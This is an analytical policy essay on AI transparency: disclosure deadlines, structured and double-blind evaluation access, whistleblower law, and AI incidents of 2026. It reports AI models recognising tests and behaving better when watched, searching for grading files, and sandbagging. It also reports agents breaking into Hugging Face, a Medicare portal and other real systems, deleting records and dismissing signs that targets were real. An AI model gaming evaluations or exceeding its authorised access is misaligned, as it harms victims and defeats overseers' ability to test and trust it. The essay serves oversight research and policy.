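A government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions for the public, but the NSA also has interests of its own. A weakness that endangers American secrets might also let the NSA read another country's secrets. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers got hold of the NSA's tool, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals. The NSA's early public warning in December 2026 counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the new weaknesses for itself. Even so, a body that does not break codes should also have a say in how long everyone else waits to be told.

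### Rivals and early knowledge

Secrecy protects people only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which is strong evidence that others could too. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. By then, the pause had delayed Anthropic's research by nearly two months.

Suppose, for illustration, that rivals have an even chance of making a discovery within 90 days, and that their daily chance stays constant. They would have about a 10 percent chance of making it during a two-week delay and a 75 percent chance during a six-month delay. A long delay is therefore worthwhile only if defenders make substantial use of it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian goes further and expects the NSA's proposed restrictions to fail, because foreign companies would do the research that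 Americans could not. His argument is stronger against stopping research than against briefly delaying its publication.

People who learn early can also profit. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours during the week of the warnings, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Someone with advance knowledge could have made a lot of money from these movements, though they are not evidence that anyone did, and rumours had been circulating for days. A staged disclosure should therefore include a record of who knew what and when, and a ban on trading by those people.

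A partial disclosure can also mislead. After a briefing on the findings, Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that they were a "big deal" and suggested, in a post he later deleted, that they were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Sabin argues that the chief executive and others filled in the missing details with alarming interpretations, and that people may not believe the next warning. A clear statement of severity on 2 December, in one notice instead of two, would have revealed little to an attacker and might have prevented some of the alarm.

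### Fixed deadlines for software flaws

People who find flaws in software have long faced a similar problem. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before the software's maker fixes it, but if they tell only the maker, the maker may do nothing. Many therefore tell the maker privately and set a date on which they will publish, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally gives software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days to fix it. In 2019 Google reported that software makers had fixed about 96 percent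 of the flaws the team reported before the deadline. In 2025 the team began announcing which product was affected and when the deadline would expire within a week of reporting each flaw, without describing the flaw itself.

The deadline works because the person who found the flaw does not depend on the company that has to fix it. The company knows the date from the start and can't postpone it merely to avoid embarrassment. By contrast, Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence have no expiry date.

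Staged disclosure becomes difficult in large cases. In June 2017 Google researchers told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most computers. The companies agreed to publish in January 2018, far beyond the normal deadline, because the fixes required so much work. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out part of the secret, so the companies published six days early. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Intel had told some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government, an order that followed business relationships more than public need.

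### A deadline for model capabilities

An equivalent for frontier AI would need an event that starts the countdown to disclosure, such as a model passing an agreed test of hacking ability, and someone outside the company would have to record the date. Otherwise, a developer could call its results preliminary for as long as it liked. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published when they made their discoveries, so the public can't tell how long it waited for the warning.

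The person who discovers a dangerous capability usually works for the company that would rather keep it secret. To make a disclosure deadline credible, a regulator or embedded assessor would also have to hold the information and have the right to publish a warning once the deadline passed. An independent panel should decide on the company's requests for extensions and publish how many it grants.

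A deadline should apply only to the warning, an estimate of severity and advice on what to do. If Anthropic and OpenAI had had to publish their full methods after 90 days, they might have enabled attacks years before most organisations could replace their cryptography. A body like IBBIS could hold the methods until they were no longer dangerous.

The hardest difference to handle is that a capability has no single maker who can fix it. If a model became much better at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain systems for hospitals, banks and power grids would all need to secure them. A regulator would need a list of these people in advance and a way to inform them without making the information public. For a hacking capability, a workable schedule might be to inform the government within a week, the maintainers of the most important software within a month and the public within three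 months.

Even three months is a long time in AI. Defenders could finish preparing for one model just as its successor arrived, and they can't simply work faster. They would have more time if the countdown began when a developer forecast that a model in training was likely to pass the test, rather than at the test itself. Some of those warnings would be false alarms, but defenders who had repaired their software early would lose little.

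## Structured access: studying or using a model without possessing it

Structured access means letting chosen people use or study a model under set conditions without giving them a copy. People who maintain important software could prepare for a dangerous capability better if they could use the model before everyone else than if they were only warned about it. Outside researchers could check a developer's claims if they could study the model. A developer could also make this possible by giving both groups the model's file, but it could never take the file back.

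### The model as a tool and as information

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does useful work when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the file.

The older approach was to publish some information about a model and withhold the rest, which works badly for software. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute could use it fully. Recipients can also pass information on. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model then appeared on a public file-sharing network, according to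 *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report from the British defence institute RUSI.

Shevlane describes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer that did not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who wanted diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, or from collecting enough of its answers to train a copy. Both kinds are easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor users, change the rules and cut people off. GPT-3 was an early example of structured access, because OpenAI let approved users reach it through an online interface. OpenAI had released each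 version of GPT-2 as a downloadable file.

Outside researchers could study a model in a similar way, by sending the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings. The developer would run it and return only the results. Shevlane mentions the sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

### Levels of access

Outsiders can check more when they have deeper access to a model. The table draws on the categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input.

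| Level of access | What an outsider can check | What secret it exposes | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the product does something dangerous when asked | Little, though a rival could train a cheaper model on the answers | Rare failures, and abilities that the safeguards block |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What the underlying model can do, and how much the safeguards achieve | Weak points in the safeguards, and a model that complies with harmful requests | Abilities that the testers' questions do not bring out |
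| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training restores abilities the developer tried to remove | Methods for defeating the safety training | The reasons for the model's behaviour |
| Activations or weights | Whether the model has picked up on particular facts, such as a user's politics | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model, or all of it if someone copies the weights | How the developer trained the model, and what other versions exist |
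| Training records and staff | Whether the developer trained and tested the model as it says | Trade secrets about data and methods | Anything nobody recorded, and any records the company holds back |

A company does not have to grant these levels in order. It could, for instance, show an auditor its training records without allowing any experiments on the model. It is also hard to say in advance which details are safe to share. An expert can work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, even though these look harmless. Casper and colleagues think a small subset of the weights would usually be safe to share, but that certain calculations combining weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. They therefore want a process for settling developers' objections to particular requests.

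Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The EU's code of practice says that outside evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests. In 2025 Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. With a longer period, though, the developer may change the model before release, so that the evaluators have tested a different version.

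The code asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. It can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to queries, partial internal access and full internal access, respectively. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply while giving evaluators very different levels of access.

### Why queries are not enough for an audit

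As of early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly relied on queries. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that queries are not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, an auditor who runs 10,000 randomly chosen conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Although queries can prove that a failure exists, finding none does not rule one out without further assumptions.

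Auditors who can only send queries also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a product refuses a dangerous request, the auditors may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Deeper access helps with each of these problems. An auditor who can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output can search for failures systematically instead of guessing. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of the developer's safety training and reveal abilities that the training only suppressed.

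Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. If the auditor can only query the model, they have to try many conversations and look for pandering. If they can also see the model's activations, they can train a simple program to predict from those activations whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no such program does better than chance, the model probably does not retain the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than many conversations without pandering, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

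*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that they test the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It also states that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". However, some newer models behave differently in tests than in use, which weakens this last argument.

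The main objection to deeper access is that secrets will leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run almost any analysis through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Companies could also admit auditors to secure rooms, as they do with some on-site assessors, and bind them by contract. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

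### What researchers say they need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied models built by the researchers' own firm. Only one of the 18 academic papers studied a model built by its researchers' own institution, and ten relied on models that anyone could download.

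The access researchers needed depended on what they studied. Five of the 15 papers on testing models used only a developer's online interface. None of the 25 papers on models' inner workings did, because such research requires access to the internals, which those interfaces did not provide.

Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Downloadable models were not always a substitute. One researcher wanted to study how models keep track of words that a user has replaced with letters such as *x* and *y*. GPT-4 did this well, but the large downloadable models did it poorly, so examining how they did it was less useful.

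Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were using. Bucknall and Trager describe a published study whose author assumed that a model had been trained in a certain way and tried to explain its behaviour on that basis. The author later learned that the assumption was wrong, which made the explanations irrelevant. The developer would have prevented the mistake by publishing a sentence or two about the model's training.

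Bucknall and Trager recommend a special interface for trusted researchers. It would let them fine-tune models, see output probabilities, compare related models of different sizes, and learn more about how the developer trained each one. They also want developers to keep old versions available so that other researchers can repeat an experiment. Keeping them available would take some computing power but reveal no new secrets.

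### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Evaluators have secrets to protect as well. They need to keep their test questions out of the model's training data, and questions about hacking or weapons may be too sensitive to send to a company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a good arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets.

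A secure enclave is one way to do this. It is a sealed part of a computer whose hardware stops even the machine's operator from looking inside, and which can certify what software is running there. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure that uses PySyft, free software made by the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares its model, the evaluator prepares its test, and they agree to go ahead.
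2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts the agreed software in it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version for the other to practise on.
4. Each uploads its real model or test, which the other cannot see.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results.

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the trial used an old model, GPT-2, and public questions, so neither side had secrets to protect. Falcon, Wagh and colleagues called the trial small-scale in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* and said such methods had not yet been shown to be practical.

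The first trial with real secrets tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google's contracts had already kept outsiders' questions confidential. The enclave lets evaluators rely on hardware and cryptography instead of Google's promises.

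This is an advance, but so far a narrow one. Flash-Lite is a small model that was already on the market, and nobody has yet reported a similar test of a company's largest unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues warned in January that enclaves needed to handle large computations more efficiently. The August trial consisted of questions and answers, so it protected the test but didn't give evaluators a deeper view of the model. In principle, evaluators could also use an enclave to analyze activations if the developer agreed.

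Even with better technology, an evaluator would still need to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses, perhaps by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights in both places. An evaluator who has to prepare a test in advance would also be less free to follow up an odd result than an embedded assessor.

A trusted person can do a similar job for material that no automatic test can assess. Apollo Research proposes that independent experts review the sensitive details of a training run and report only their conclusion. This would protect the developer's secrets, but readers would have to trust the reviewer's judgment. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic has the same weakness. An enclave's output is easier to trust because both sides can agree beforehand exactly what it will calculate.

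### Claude Mythos Preview

Structured access also determines who can use a powerful model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers, reportedly including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. According to UN Today, the ability came from general improvements in reasoning, so a developer could easily produce such a model without planning to.

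Anthropic chose about 40 technology firms and some institutions to receive access to the model, along with credits to pay for using it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that the company committed $100 million to an initiative called Project Glasswing, which helps providers of critical infrastructure strengthen their systems. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, so the public did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's description of the danger.

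The defenders gained a head start and the money to use it. How much this helped depends on how many flaws they repaired before others caught up. UN Today suggested that downloadable models as capable as the best closed ones might be widely available within a year. Organisations outside the chosen group benefited only indirectly, when a firm inside it fixed software they also used.

Later in April, according to Just Security, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models despite the restrictions. A developer can still cut off intruders who have only used a model on its servers, but not those who have copied the weights.

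Just Security considers Anthropic's decision reasonable but objects that the company made it alone. No regulator could have required the restrictions, and no government could have stopped a general release. Another company might decide differently about the same abilities. UN Today makes the same complaint, though it acknowledges that Anthropic gave up revenue to control who got access first.

Shevlane anticipated the criticism that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied that open release does not share this power, because it lets everyone use a model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. He also doubted that open release would mainly help the weak, since an employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. Both points are sound, but they do not justify letting the company set the rules for access. Shevlane suggested that governments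 or independent bodies could set them instead.

IBBIS's control of protein-design data shows that someone other than the developer or researcher can choose the recipients. For a model like Mythos, the company could propose a list and a public body could add to it, giving priority to hospitals, water companies and volunteer software projects that aren't important customers for any company. This might take a few weeks longer. It would also require officials to know about the model early enough, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order that strengthens the state's claim to examine models before anyone else.

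### Whether overseers can judge what they see

Access removes secrecy, but it helps overseers little if they cannot understand what it reveals. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that this lack of understanding is becoming the main difficulty. Rost compares six arrangements for overseeing technology, including American courts' use of software to predict reoffending, the regulation of medical devices, and AI companies' voluntary commitments. The courts' software predicts little better than untrained volunteers do, and any statistician could assess it if its maker disclosed the method. Rost thinks that even complete disclosure may not be enough for overseers to assess frontier AI.

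Rost identifies six reasons why an overseer may be unable to see what is going on:

- A company keeps information secret.
- There is too much to review.
- Technical bodies turn a law's aims into standards that the public cannot follow.
- No reliable way of measuring the thing exists. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but a test cannot prove that a model lacks an ability.
- The system detects the test and changes its behaviour.
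- The company being overseen also sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results.

Disclosure cures the first, in Rost's view, and helps with the second and third, but cannot cure the rest.

The comparison is weak evidence of a trend. Rost rated each arrangement on six qualities, such as accountability, and counted how many were strained or failing. The count was three for the courts' software, one for medical devices, three for the EU's AI Act, four for Britain's AI Security Institute and six for the voluntary commitments. Medical devices did best, although many are more sophisticated than the courts' software, probably because their regulator has strong powers and long experience. Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions, and that one person made all the ratings.

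The last problem on the list, that companies assess their own work, is different in kind because outsiders can do the assessing without first needing greater expertise. Outside assessors have begun to do this at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they have no authority over the companies.

Models' recognition of tests is much better evidence for Rost's claim. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of this recognition rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. A model did more covert harm when researchers removed its awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on believing it was being tested.

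Rost cites research in which models distinguished tests from real use with nearly 80 percent accuracy. A model that recognises a test may not exploit it, but one that did would be very hard to catch with queries. In the earlier illustration, an auditor who ran 10,000 conversations had about a 10 percent chance of seeing a rare danger. If the model recognised four out of five tests and behaved well in those, the chance would fall to about 2 percent. An enclave would not help, because the model would still see the questions that the enclave hides from the company.

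Disguising a test is difficult too. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to reveal nothing about its surroundings. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

However, this evidence does not show that access has stopped working. Researchers could learn that awareness was changing a model's behaviour because they could alter the awareness and observe the effect, which takes more than ordinary queries. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators now need to see models' internals. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming comes from reading their written reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers towards designs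 that do not reason in readable text. If that happened, full access would reveal less than it does now.

Secrecy is also still the larger obstacle in most documented cases. METR could interpret much of what it saw at Anthropic, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. The Australian government needed no special expertise to understand that an agent had broken into its website. Rost's problem does apply to one important question, whether a capable model is hiding something, and it will probably apply to others as models improve.

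Overseers could narrow the gap by using powerful models themselves. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that employees of AI companies may soon have far better models than anyone outside, and calls for outside safety researchers and auditors to have the same ones. An auditor with a strong model could read far more training records and devise more convincing tests. Auditors would want access to models from several companies, because the developer's own model might be the one in doubt and relying on it alone would be unwise. Some decisions also don't require understanding a system. As Rost observes, a regulator with the power to shut a system down can do so without knowing how it works.

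## Employees, incidents and leaks: information that comes out without consent

Embedded assessors, structured access and most staged disclosures depend on an AI company's consent. Even when the law requires a report, the company usually writes it. Outsiders who rely on these channels alone cannot tell what the company has left out. They also need sources the company does not control, such as an employee who goes to the authorities or an accident that somebody else notices.

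An employee could help a regulator without revealing many secrets. In Dye's model, a company that has run a test can stay silent and pass for one that has not. If an employee told the regulator only that the company had run a certain test in March, the company could no longer do this, and the regulator could ask for the results. An employee could also reveal that an unreleased model exists. This would help with the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which officials need information about a model before they can demand information about it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which companies to investigate.

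### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that their employer has broken the law's other rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or enforce a contract that forbids such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

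New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper. Employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that Act. Workers can go straight to the authorities, and they can go to the press if the authorities do not act in time, normally within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring such a risk could be a breach. But the directive would do little for a researcher fired by OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco.

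A federal bill would come closer to the European rules. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. The protection would cover reports to Congress as well as to regulators, and an employment contract could not waive it.

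Existing American laws protect employees least when they report conduct that is worrying but legal. No law limits how long an internal agent may run without supervision or sets how much of its work a person must review. A Californian employee alarmed by either would be protected for reporting it only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who misjudged this could lose their job and face a claim for breach of confidentiality.

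In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, according to *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* in the technology newsletter Platformer. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A few weeks earlier, after press reports, OpenAI had dropped agreements under which departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company.

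Platformer objected, fairly, that the letter gave few details. Confidentiality agreements are part of the reason, because people who have signed them can safely describe a problem only in general terms.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

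OpenAI was less specific. It told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

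The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October and gave their own accounts on social media. Each had heard a different reason:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.
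- **Wang** said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

They also denied being the source for The Information's 1 September article about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, keep its promise to admit outside assessors, and let its safety researchers talk openly with people outside the company.

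OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

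Both sides could be partly right. A company has to enforce its rules on confidential information, and someone doing valuable safety work can still break them. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, such as the privacy of the people involved. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers leaked secrets or merely spoke frankly to an evaluator the company had invited.

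Outsiders have faced the same difficulty before. In 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

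SB 53 probably would not have helped the three researchers much. Korbak and Balesni may well have had the kind of job it covers, but METR is not among the recipients it lists for disclosures. California could add to that list approved outside evaluators who are bound to keep what they learn confidential. An employee could then take a technical concern to someone with the expertise to judge it, which an attorney general's office may lack.

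### The effect on colleagues

The researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, were making current employees "afraid to speak". Wang said colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. She thought the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. These reports come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, so they are not independent evidence. But colleagues who were afraid to speak would be unlikely to confirm them in public.

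A modest increase in fear could make a report much less likely. In a hypothetical example, 50 people know about a dangerous test result and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, so the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance that anyone does falls to 39 percent. If the company also tells only 10 people, it falls to 10 percent.

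The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. It did not, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. But those agreements restrict contact with staff. If an employee approaches Apollo's assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about the company's reaction is unlikely to approach assessors on those terms.

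### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

Incidents can reveal information that nobody inside a company chose to disclose. The table gives the main dates for several cases in 2026. The Hugging Face dates come mostly from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a presentation by OpenAI.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When government was told | When the public learned |
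|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | By 16 July | 20 July | Not stated | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | April onwards | 24 July | Not stated | 30 July |
| Claude model breaks into outside systems in a fourth incident | January | August | Not stated | By 10 September |

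Except at Hugging Face, the companies took longer to find the incidents than to disclose them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company started its review on 23 July, found the first three intrusions the next day and told the public within a week. But the earliest of the three had happened in April. On 10 September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

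Governments can also be slow. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice it for almost 36 hours. Information Age reports that the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Government staff meanwhile worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A named contact for urgent AI incidents could have saved about a week.

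Only the Hugging Face attack became public without the developer's consent. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI's disclosure the next day prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found other intrusions. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed these intrusions, so the public might never have heard about them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Anthropic deserves credit for doing so, but it began looking only after a victim's announcement had exposed a problem at OpenAI.

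### What the incidents revealed

The Hugging Face attack exposed earlier warnings. In May, OpenAI's agents had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI repaired the damage, but the public did not learn of these events until August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI also disclosed in its technical report that a highly capable model it used only internally had been responsible for much of the attack.

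A duty to report near misses could have alerted a regulator to the outage. If OpenAI understood the cause on 4 July, as its response suggests, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 7 July, more than a week before Hugging Face announced the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 19 July.

The Medicare breach revealed that an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was working on live government websites. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

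Anthropic's models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic later acknowledged that its safety tests before release had not revealed the risk of such severe misbehaviour.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

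Anthropic's quick disclosure in July was therefore incomplete and too favourable to its models. It was still better than waiting until September, because it gave other developers an early reason to check their own tests. Anthropic also released a full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which lets outsiders examine its revised explanation.

### What changed afterwards

The Hugging Face attack put more pressure on developers than most published test results do. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. According to NPR, the attack also contributed to an Anthropic researcher's resignation, and the researcher's warnings caught lawmakers' attention. On 10 August, members of Congress complained in a letter to Sam Altman that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released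 the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The pledges to admit embedded assessors followed in September.

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the attack. It also planned to monitor its models more closely and to strengthen and centralise its incident response. It later split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The Next Web acknowledges that this could help by placing biology and cybersecurity specialists with the engineers who build the systems. But a specialist who reports to the people building a system may find it harder to object to their plans.

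Australia's prime minister raised the Medicare breach at the United Nations and with Altman. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also strengthened its case for its planned AI safety law.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the intrusions. It later added monitors that can block dangerous actions as they happen and set new requirements for outside companies that run such tests. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, lasting at least eight weeks, in which its employees may share confidential information with METR. Written permission like this would help people in Korbak's position, because the company could not easily object later to a conversation it had authorised.

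### Early warnings and reliable evidence

Incidents give outsiders unusually credible evidence because they can confirm what happened through victims and computer records. Incidents also create leverage, since a government can hardly ignore an intrusion into its own website. But the evidence arrives after the harm. Although the known harm in these cases was limited, the first visible failure of a more capable model could do more.

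Employees can speak before anything goes wrong. The article about Astra, whoever its source was, concerned how well OpenAI could monitor the model. Outsiders could use such a warning to prevent harm, but they would struggle to check it. A regulator could check it without making the information public, and more easily if the report named a particular test, document or meeting. Reporting to a regulator is also safer than going straight to the press, because competitors and attackers would not learn the information. The European rule, which protects disclosure to the press mainly when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, is a reasonable compromise.

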